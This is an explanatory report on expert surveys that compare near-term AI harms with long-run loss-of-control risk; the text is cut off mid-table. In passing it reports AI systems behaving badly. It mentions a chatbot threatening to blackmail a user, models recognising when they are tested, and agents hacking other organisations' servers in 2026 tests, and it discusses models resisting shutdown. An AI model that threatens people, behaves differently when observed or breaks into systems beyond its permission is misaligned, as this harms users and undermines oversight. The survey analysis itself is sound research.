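# How AI researchers rank near-term safety and control concerns against long-run control risks

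## What is being ranked and who is asked

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers matter most. Some put near-term concerns first. These are actual or possible harms from AI systems that exist now or are expected within about five years, such as misinformation, cyberattacks, and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) acting outside their instructions. Others put long-run control risk first, the risk that people permanently lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems much more capable than today's. The worry about control goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might act too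 slowly to keep effective control of their machines. Since 2016, survey researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, as well as safety specialists, company staff and national security professionals, about these dangers.

Two of the largest surveys asked different questions and got results that seem to contradict each other. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers to name their greatest worry, and only 3% named existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

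Both results can be true. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe some decades away may still be more troubled by the fake videos circulating this week, and may well name them if she can give only one answer. There are signs of this within a single survey. When Grace and colleagues asked the same pool of researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest.

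### Four meanings of a ranking

People may rank AI risks by top worry, probability, expected severity or priority. A top worry is the risk a respondent names or picks first when asked what concerns them most, however likely they think it is. Probability is how likely the respondent thinks the harm is, usually by a stated date. Expected severity is the average of the possible levels of harm, weighted by their probabilities. Priority is the share of work or money a problem should get, which depends partly on how much good the extra effort would do.

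One person can rank the same concerns differently under these meanings without inconsistency. A hypothetical researcher looking thirty years ahead might think it 90% likely that AI-made misinformation does serious harm, which she scores at 10 points. She might think it 10% likely that people lose control of AI with a result as bad as extinction, which she scores at 1,000 points. She would rank misinformation far higher by probability, but loss of control far higher by expected severity, since 90% of 10 is 9 points and 10% of 1,000 is 100 points.

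Suppose she has a million dollars to spend and believes it would remove a tenth of the expected harm from misinformation, which is 0.9 points, but only one part in 200 of the expected harm from loss of control, which is 0.5 points. Misinformation now ranks first again. She could name either one as her top worry, and her answer might depend on what she had read recently. If she named misinformation, she would fall outside the 3% in one survey but inside the 38% to 51% in the other.

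| Basis of the invented researcher's ranking | Misinformation | Loss of control | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% | Misinformation |
| Expected severity, in open-ended points | 9 | 100 | Loss of control |
| Expected severity, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | Misinformation |
| Harm that $1 million would prevent, in points | 0.9 | 0.5 | Misinformation |

The third row of the table uses a scale with a ceiling, which changes the result by favoring likely, moderate harms over unlikely, extreme ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Its scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and level 5 covered anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so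 extinction scores no higher than a disaster that kills two million people. Suppose the invented researcher puts serious misinformation at level 3, loss of control at level 5, and the absence of either at level 1. With her beliefs unchanged, misinformation now averages 2.8 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) and loss of control 1.4 (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1).

Real experts' answers diverge in similar ways. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th among the risks experts picked as top concerns and 20th by expected severity. The study's design may explain some of that gap, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields but could pick their top concerns from all 24. Ratings of importance and priority also differed when Grace and colleagues presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will deliver what people ask for instead of what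 they want. Most respondents called this at least a very important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Some questions mix the meanings, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A respondent who says a scenario deserves "extreme concern" may think it likely, disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which from their data.

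### Why near-term and long-run are not clean categories

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" to cover four separate dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Problems often don't fit the usual picture, in which near-term ones are current, well understood and limited, and long-term ones are distant, speculative and enormous. For example, biased software that is already in use could entrench inequalities for generations. Saeri and colleagues asked about catastrophes within five years, which are near-term by date but have the severity usually associated with long-term problems.

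This confusion has already affected how people use surveys. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited survey data to argue that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity because experts did not expect it soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superhuman AI was close. The survey had measured when experts expected the technology, not how dangerous they thought it would be.

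Some definitions don't depend on dates. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses definitions from the risk researcher Seth Baum. He counts AI as near-term if it already exists or has a clear path to being built, and as long-term if it has at least human-level general intelligence, even if it arrives next year.

Several problems are also both near-term and long-run concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers guided by more than 100 experts, classes both unreliable AI and loss of control as malfunctions. An agent that works unsupervised can do damage before anyone steps in, and a system that permanently escaped human control would also have to work unsupervised, for much longer. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intend, already occurs in mild forms. For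 example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user, which nobody had meant it to do. It is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. Weak oversight is also both a present and a future problem. Models now often recognize when they are being tested, so a developer could miss an ordinary defect in a current product or a dangerous capability in a later one.

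The events of summer 2026 show how hard it has become to sort these concerns. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. A respondent could reasonably describe these incidents as a cybersecurity problem, as unreliable agents or as an early form of loss of control, and each description would fall into a different survey category. O'Donovan and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they sorted their free-text answers, counting "existential risk", "alignment and control", "disempowerment" and the lack of a "human in the loop" as four separate worries.

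"Loss of control" has no settled meaning, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that resisted shutdown for a few hours would arguably meet the code's definition but clearly not the report's, so someone with the code's definition in mind should give loss of control a higher probability.

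The terms for the worst outcomes are just as loose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples of prominent writers who use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. In their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which is broader than extinction alone and so should produce higher estimates.

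A ranking also treats the risks as competing concerns, even though one may contribute to another. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that near-term problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later dangers from advanced AI. A researcher who accepts that might rank misinformation first partly because she worries about long-run control.

### The groups surveyed

The largest surveys are of people who publish AI papers. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. O'Donovan and colleagues found people through an online archive of preprints, so they also reached scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About three-quarters of respondents to this second survey worked in universities or research organizations. People who publish AI papers know the technology well, but only about one in ten respondents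 to Grace and colleagues had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

AI safety specialists work on reducing the risks from AI, often from systems that do not exist yet. They have thought about these risks far more than most AI authors have. Many presumably chose the field because they already believed the danger was serious, so a high estimate from them is partly a result of who enters the field. They are also hard to list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conferences devoted exclusively to AI safety, and collected some of their safety papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

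The same study compared safety research with AI ethics, which has long dealt with injustice and other tangible harms. The two camps share research problems such as transparency and weak governance, but they compete for attention and funding and seldom discuss each other's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers, and it classified 95% as disengaged from the other field. A survey that recruits "AI risk experts" mostly from one camp is likely to reflect that camp's ranking.

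Staff of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can see systems that outsiders cannot. They also have money and careers at stake, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward anyone with a financial or political interest in the technology they assess. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect researchers' views to become harder to obtain as AI research moves into companies, whose interests encourage secrecy.

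Government and national security professionals judge AI by what it could do to a state and its defenses, and many have no technical training in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports the findings of the main recent survey of them, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the survey had 111 respondents. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), they ranged from former under secretaries in the US government to retired flag officers.

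The people who commission and write the questions have views too. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the national security survey, published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, the organization behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, focuses on existential risk. They present their own 3% result as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to speculative dangers. These views are relevant to which questions each team thought worth asking, but they don't make the answers false.

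### Basic survey terms

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws the people it invites. No complete list of AI researchers exists, so each team builds a substitute from publication records. This excludes anyone who does not publish, including many engineers at companies.

In 2023, 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited to their survey answered it. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invitees who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their final analysis are about 4% of those invited.

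A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer differ from those who do not. This can happen through self-selection, when people interested in the subject answer more often. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and assume that some self-selection affected their results. Grace and colleagues paid respondents and limited what the invitation revealed about the topic. They looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

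The median is the middle answer when all answers are put in order, and the mean is the average, which a few very high answers can raise. In the 2023 survey, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI was 5% and the mean was 9%. A headline about what "the average researcher" believes could therefore correctly use either number.

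## Surveys that ask for probabilities and levels of concern

Several research teams have asked AI experts to estimate the probability of disaster. In an early example, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that machines far more intelligent than people would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Müller and Bostrom told one group, the 100 most cited people in AI, in a letter that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients could guess from the title that he saw dangers, which may have affected who replied.

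### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has since asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in several surveys. Katja Grace led the first in 2016 and others in 2022 and 2023. She and her colleagues published the results of the last two together in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

For the 2016 and 2022 waves, the team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Another survey was recruiting from the same group in 2022, so AI Impacts selected a random half of them. It contacted about 4,271 people and 738 responded (17%), according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher.

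In 2023 Grace and colleagues widened the pool to six venues by adding three conferences and a journal. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published there in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, answered at least one question. The team had first tested two invitations on about 1,000 people each, one offering $50 and the other nothing. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team made the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

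Each respondent got a random selection of questions and, on some topics, one of several wordings chosen at random. Respondents answered 96% of the questions they saw on average, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. Critics often see that a few hundred people answered a question about extinction and wrongly conclude that the rest skipped it. Because the wordings were assigned at random, a difference between the answers of groups who got different wordings must come from the wording or from chance.

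### Probabilities of an extremely bad outcome

All respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 on, respondents also got one of several direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about future AI advances in general, another about human inability to control advanced AI, and a third, added in 2023, about AI advances within the next 100 years.

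The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues, the 2022 write-up, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A dash means that none of these sources gives an exact figure.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
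| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median answer to the first question was 5% in all three waves, while the mean rose and then fell. New venues probably don't explain the drop in the mean between 2022 and 2023, since the answers of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences were very similar to those of the full sample.

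The median has stayed steady, but researchers disagree too widely for any single number to represent their views. In 2022 a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and almost half put it at 10% or more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared researchers' 2023 answers to the general extinction question with answers from chatbots. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

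In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of those asked answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

Other teams have found somewhat lower figures. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey sent to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, but the survey reworded the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts warns against a direct comparison. In a 2022 forecasting exercise cited by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction by 2100. AI experts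 gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%.

### Why the wordings give different numbers

The median probability for extinction caused by a failure to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd because the first is one form of the second, so it cannot be more likely. After the 2022 wave, AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One was chance, since each wording had gone to only about 150 people. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a more detailed story as more likely because it fits one's picture of how such things happen.

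The 2023 data favor the second explanation, because the same gap appeared with many more respondents. If answers to the control question varied about as much as Kauk found for the general question, chance alone would produce a three-point difference between the two means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though. People answer such questions in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. With the general wording, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median was 5%. With the control wording, 51% did, which was just enough to move the median to 10%.

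The 100-year question gave lower figures than the general one, as expected, because it excludes later disasters. The difference was small, so either most respondents who worry about extinction expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

The question with five outcomes had the lowest mean in 2023, even though it told respondents to assume that very powerful AI would exist, which should raise the estimate if anything. The format is a likely reason. Answers to the five-outcome question must add up to 100%, so a person who would answer "50%" to a direct question about extinction has to fit every other possible future into the remaining half. The question also includes "extremely good" as an outcome, which may remind people of what could go right.

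Wording had far larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, even though the two milestones are nearly the same. Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events first, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning.

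Grace doubts that AI researchers who write "5%" mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that a person with one in a million in mind would round to 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare dangers, give somewhat higher answers than the rest. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that most respondents see a real risk, but it doesn't make 5% a measurement of that risk, and Grace calls the figures rough estimates.

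### Checks for participation bias

Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part in the 2023 survey. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so a representative sample might have given slightly higher numbers.

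The team also compared respondents by how much they said they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. This could be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

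One table in the paper's appendix suggests a much wider gap, but it may be unreliable. In it, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. Only 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more, so if the table were right, almost none of the roughly 970 people between those two groups would have done so.

In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit partway through because they disliked the questions. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

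These checks make it implausible that a small group of committed activists produced the 5% median, but a milder bias is harder to rule out. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A demographic comparison could easily miss a difference of that size. A true median of 3% rather than 5% would matter little for policy, but the exact figure deserves less weight than it usually gets.

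### Which scenarios researchers found most concerning

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also described eleven scenarios to about half of the respondents and asked whether each deserved "no", "a little", "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. The table follows their order, from most to least extreme concern. They give exact shares for six scenarios, and the shares for the other five are between 30% and 71%.

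| Place | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
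| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | 30–71% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | 30–71% |
| 8 | People spend less time with each other and more with AI | 30–71% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | 30–71% |
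| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | 30–71% |

Misinformation, manipulation, authoritarian control and inequality take the first four places, and the two scenarios about misaligned AI come seventh and tenth. By this measure, AI researchers rank near-term concerns above long-run control risk, although more than 30% of respondents found even the lowest-ranked scenario substantially or extremely concerning.

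An engineered virus could kill enormous numbers of people, and that scenario drew about as much concern as authoritarian control, so respondents were not simply more concerned about moderate harms than extreme ones. The two misalignment scenarios seem to rank lower because respondents doubted that an AI system would come to seek power. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent considered only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not.

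The question's framing may also have lowered concern about these scenarios. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, only six years before the thirty-year period ends, and many of them would therefore expect any loss of control to come after that period. The tenth scenario also sounds fairly mild. It describes a reduced human role in making decisions, which some people might see as ordinary automation, and doesn't specify whether the change could be reversed.

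### Objections and replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was on the 2023 list of 20,000 researchers but declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

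The survey's design largely answers the objection about the assumption, which applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three direct questions about extinction. Those produced equal or higher numbers. Dietterich's broader complaint, that the questions encourage alarm, is stronger. The direct questions mention only a disaster, and no version asks how likely AI is to save humanity from one. Grace replies in the FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. The concern ratings give her some support. The misalignment scenarios ranked seventh and tenth, and one would expect them to rank higher if the questionnaire had steered people toward fear of runaway AI.

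Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He also feared that this speculation distracts from more urgent problems. Grace and colleagues meet the first objection only in part. One wording names a cause, the inability to control AI, and another sets a limit of 100 years. Neither describes what the AI systems can do or the steps that lead to disaster, so two people who both answer "10%" may have different events in mind. Grace also lists as a weakness that the direct questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to each. Some respondents' written comments suggest that literal extinction accounts for a small part.

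Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze risk carefully before they answer, and they do not have to give reasons. Grace doesn't really dispute this. She defends the survey because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show that this is false. Unexamined opinions are enough to refute that claim, but they are a poor basis for deciding how large the risk is. Dietterich would rather see money go to detailed studies of each risk and benefit.

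Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Critics told Scientific American that Open Philanthropy and other backers of AI Impacts promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her stronger defense is the survey's procedure. The team registered its 2023 survey and analysis in advance, kept nearly the same questions from wave to wave and published the anonymized answers, which let Kauk reuse them. Outsiders can therefore check the results, though such checks can't show whether Grace asked the right questions.

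Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that none of the six venues is a conference on AI ethics. The survey therefore leaves out many specialists in present-day harms, who might well have pushed the near-term concerns further ahead. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. They were less likely to respond, but this hardly affected the result. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more, against 58% overall. Among those who had spent twenty years or more in their field, 48% did.

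The critics mostly worry that the sample exaggerates danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a different possible bias, in which surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be more harmful.

### Later waves and the age of the answers

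Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024 and in October 2025 described its results as "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026, and they do not appear to have come out since. In November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark for human experts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports one of the newer polls of researchers, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That finding is about what should be done, so it does not update the 2023 probabilities.

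Respondents gave those probabilities more than three years ago, in October 2023. That was less than a year after ChatGPT launched and long before AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026. Some of their other forecasts now look wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

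The surveys offer little evidence that researchers who have watched such progress now give higher probabilities of disaster. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

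## Surveys that ask researchers to name or pick their worries

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers responded to dangers that someone else had described. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Other teams have given researchers a list of concerns and asked them to pick from it or rate each item. The resulting rankings depend a great deal on the method and on what the list contains.

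### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL team found its respondents through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the site's sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. On June 20, 2024, the team began emailing 99,516 of them, chosen at random. It sent two reminders and closed the survey on July 22.

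Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey (the 7.6% the paper reports) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed the 4,260 finished surveys from people who had also clicked "yes" on a consent form (4.3%). Of those respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry, so the 3.4% is based on answers from fewer than one in 25 of the people invited.

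With a response rate this low, even a large sample can be misleading, but only a large error would change the main finding. For existential risk to be the top worry of 10% of everyone invited, nonrespondents would have to name it about three times as often as respondents did. Nothing in the survey suggests or rules out a gap that large.

Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. China's share might have been higher if the questionnaire had not been in English only. Four in five respondents were men, 71% had a PhD, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

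### What researchers named

The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand instead. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and coded every answer, assigning up to three categories to each. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper gives no measure of how often a second coder would have made the same choices.

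The table shows the sixteen most common categories.

| Place | Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 5 | Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| 6 | General effects on society | 5.2% |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 9–12 | Privacy; poor performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
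| 13 | Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| 14–15 | Inequality; "black box" systems that nobody can explain | 3.8% each |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominates. The first two categories both concern people who use AI badly, and they overlap. The paper's example of "misuse", an answer about AI "in the wrong hands", could equally count as malicious use. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues call these worries "downstream" because they concern what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. Smaller groups worried about the technology itself or the companies behind it.

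The exact order matters less further down the list. About 126 people named existential risk and about 149 named each of the four worries tied at 4.0%, so a second sample of the same size could easily put them in a different order. But it would be very unlikely to move existential risk ahead of malicious use, which about 394 people named.

### How the categories affect the ranking

"Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, so it is closely related to existential risk. The two shares add up to 7.4%, but this counts twice anyone whose answer received both codes. The combined share is therefore between 4.0%, if every answer about existential risk also received the alignment code, and 7.4%, if none did.

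The four downstream worries offer a hint about the combined share for alignment and existential risk. Their shares add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so double counting was modest. A similar overlap would put alignment and existential risk together at just under 7%, about level with jobs. The real overlap may be larger, because a single sentence about machines taking over could easily be coded as both.

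Several smaller categories also relate to long-run control risk, including advanced AI (2.0%), a lack of human oversight in decisions (1.9%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the disempowerment category predicted that people will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable and general. The AI Impacts questions about extinction would also have covered that outcome. The combined share for all six categories is between 4.0% and 13.9%.

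The top of that range is higher than the share for malicious use, so a different set of categories could have put control first. A fair comparison, though, would merge the near-term categories in the same way. Misinformation, manipulation, fraud, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from people add up to as much as 13.4%, and the downstream worries are well ahead of both groups. At least 86% of answers received none of the six codes related to control, a result that depends less on how the categories are grouped than the sixteenth-place ranking does.

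### Differences between groups of researchers

The UCL team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match or outdo people at most tasks, but the team gave no definition or date. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, and the rest chose neither.

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), though the reason is less obvious. Beliefs about where AI is heading affect what researchers worry about, but disbelief in AGI cannot be the main reason so few named existential risk or alignment, since only 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable did so.

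Differences by employer were smaller. Among researchers in companies, 7% named hype and 9% named jobs, compared with 4% and 7% of the others. Almost nobody in a company named the environment. According to Karanam, the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. This counts against the suspicion that company researchers either play down the danger to protect their employers or play it up to make their products sound powerful, though both could be happening at once. Small gaps such as the one for jobs may be due to chance, because the team compared several pairs of groups across many categories.

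Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). If half the sample had been women and nothing else had changed, about 6% of respondents would have named bias, and it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth.

### The same researchers with a checklist

The UCL team also let respondents tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that the four harms researchers most often ticked were misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%), cybercrime (59%) and reduced social interaction (47%).

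The public had the same top three, with worse customer service fourth. O'Donovan and colleagues had instead hypothesized that researchers and the public would differ markedly. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since one was global and the other British, but the team found no major differences between British respondents and the rest of the global sample.

Researchers and the public disagreed much more about benefits. 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. More than a third of the public did not believe that AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

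The checklist also shows that a researcher's top worry reveals little about their other worries. In the same group of researchers, 77% picked misinformation from the list, but only 8.8% named it in the open question. The 3.4% figure for existential risk is therefore not evidence that nearly all of them dismiss that risk.

### Pew's survey of American experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew contacted authors and speakers from 21 conferences between August and October 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, one of the technical meetings AI Impacts had used, as well as business events and two leading conferences on AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell's complaint that AI Impacts left out specialists in present-day harms therefore applies less to this sample.

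The response rate was 12%. Few people answered the first 600 invitations, so Pew rewrote the invitation to stress the importance of the topic and added a $25 gift card. Stressing the topic may have attracted people with strong views about AI, which AI Impacts had tried to avoid by saying little about its survey's subject. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities, and 40% were students.

Pew asked how concerned people were about seven problems and put the same questions to 5,410 American adults. The table shows the share who were "extremely" or "very" concerned.

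| Concern | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| AI being used to impersonate people | 65% | 78% |
| Misuse of personal information | about 60% | about 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% |
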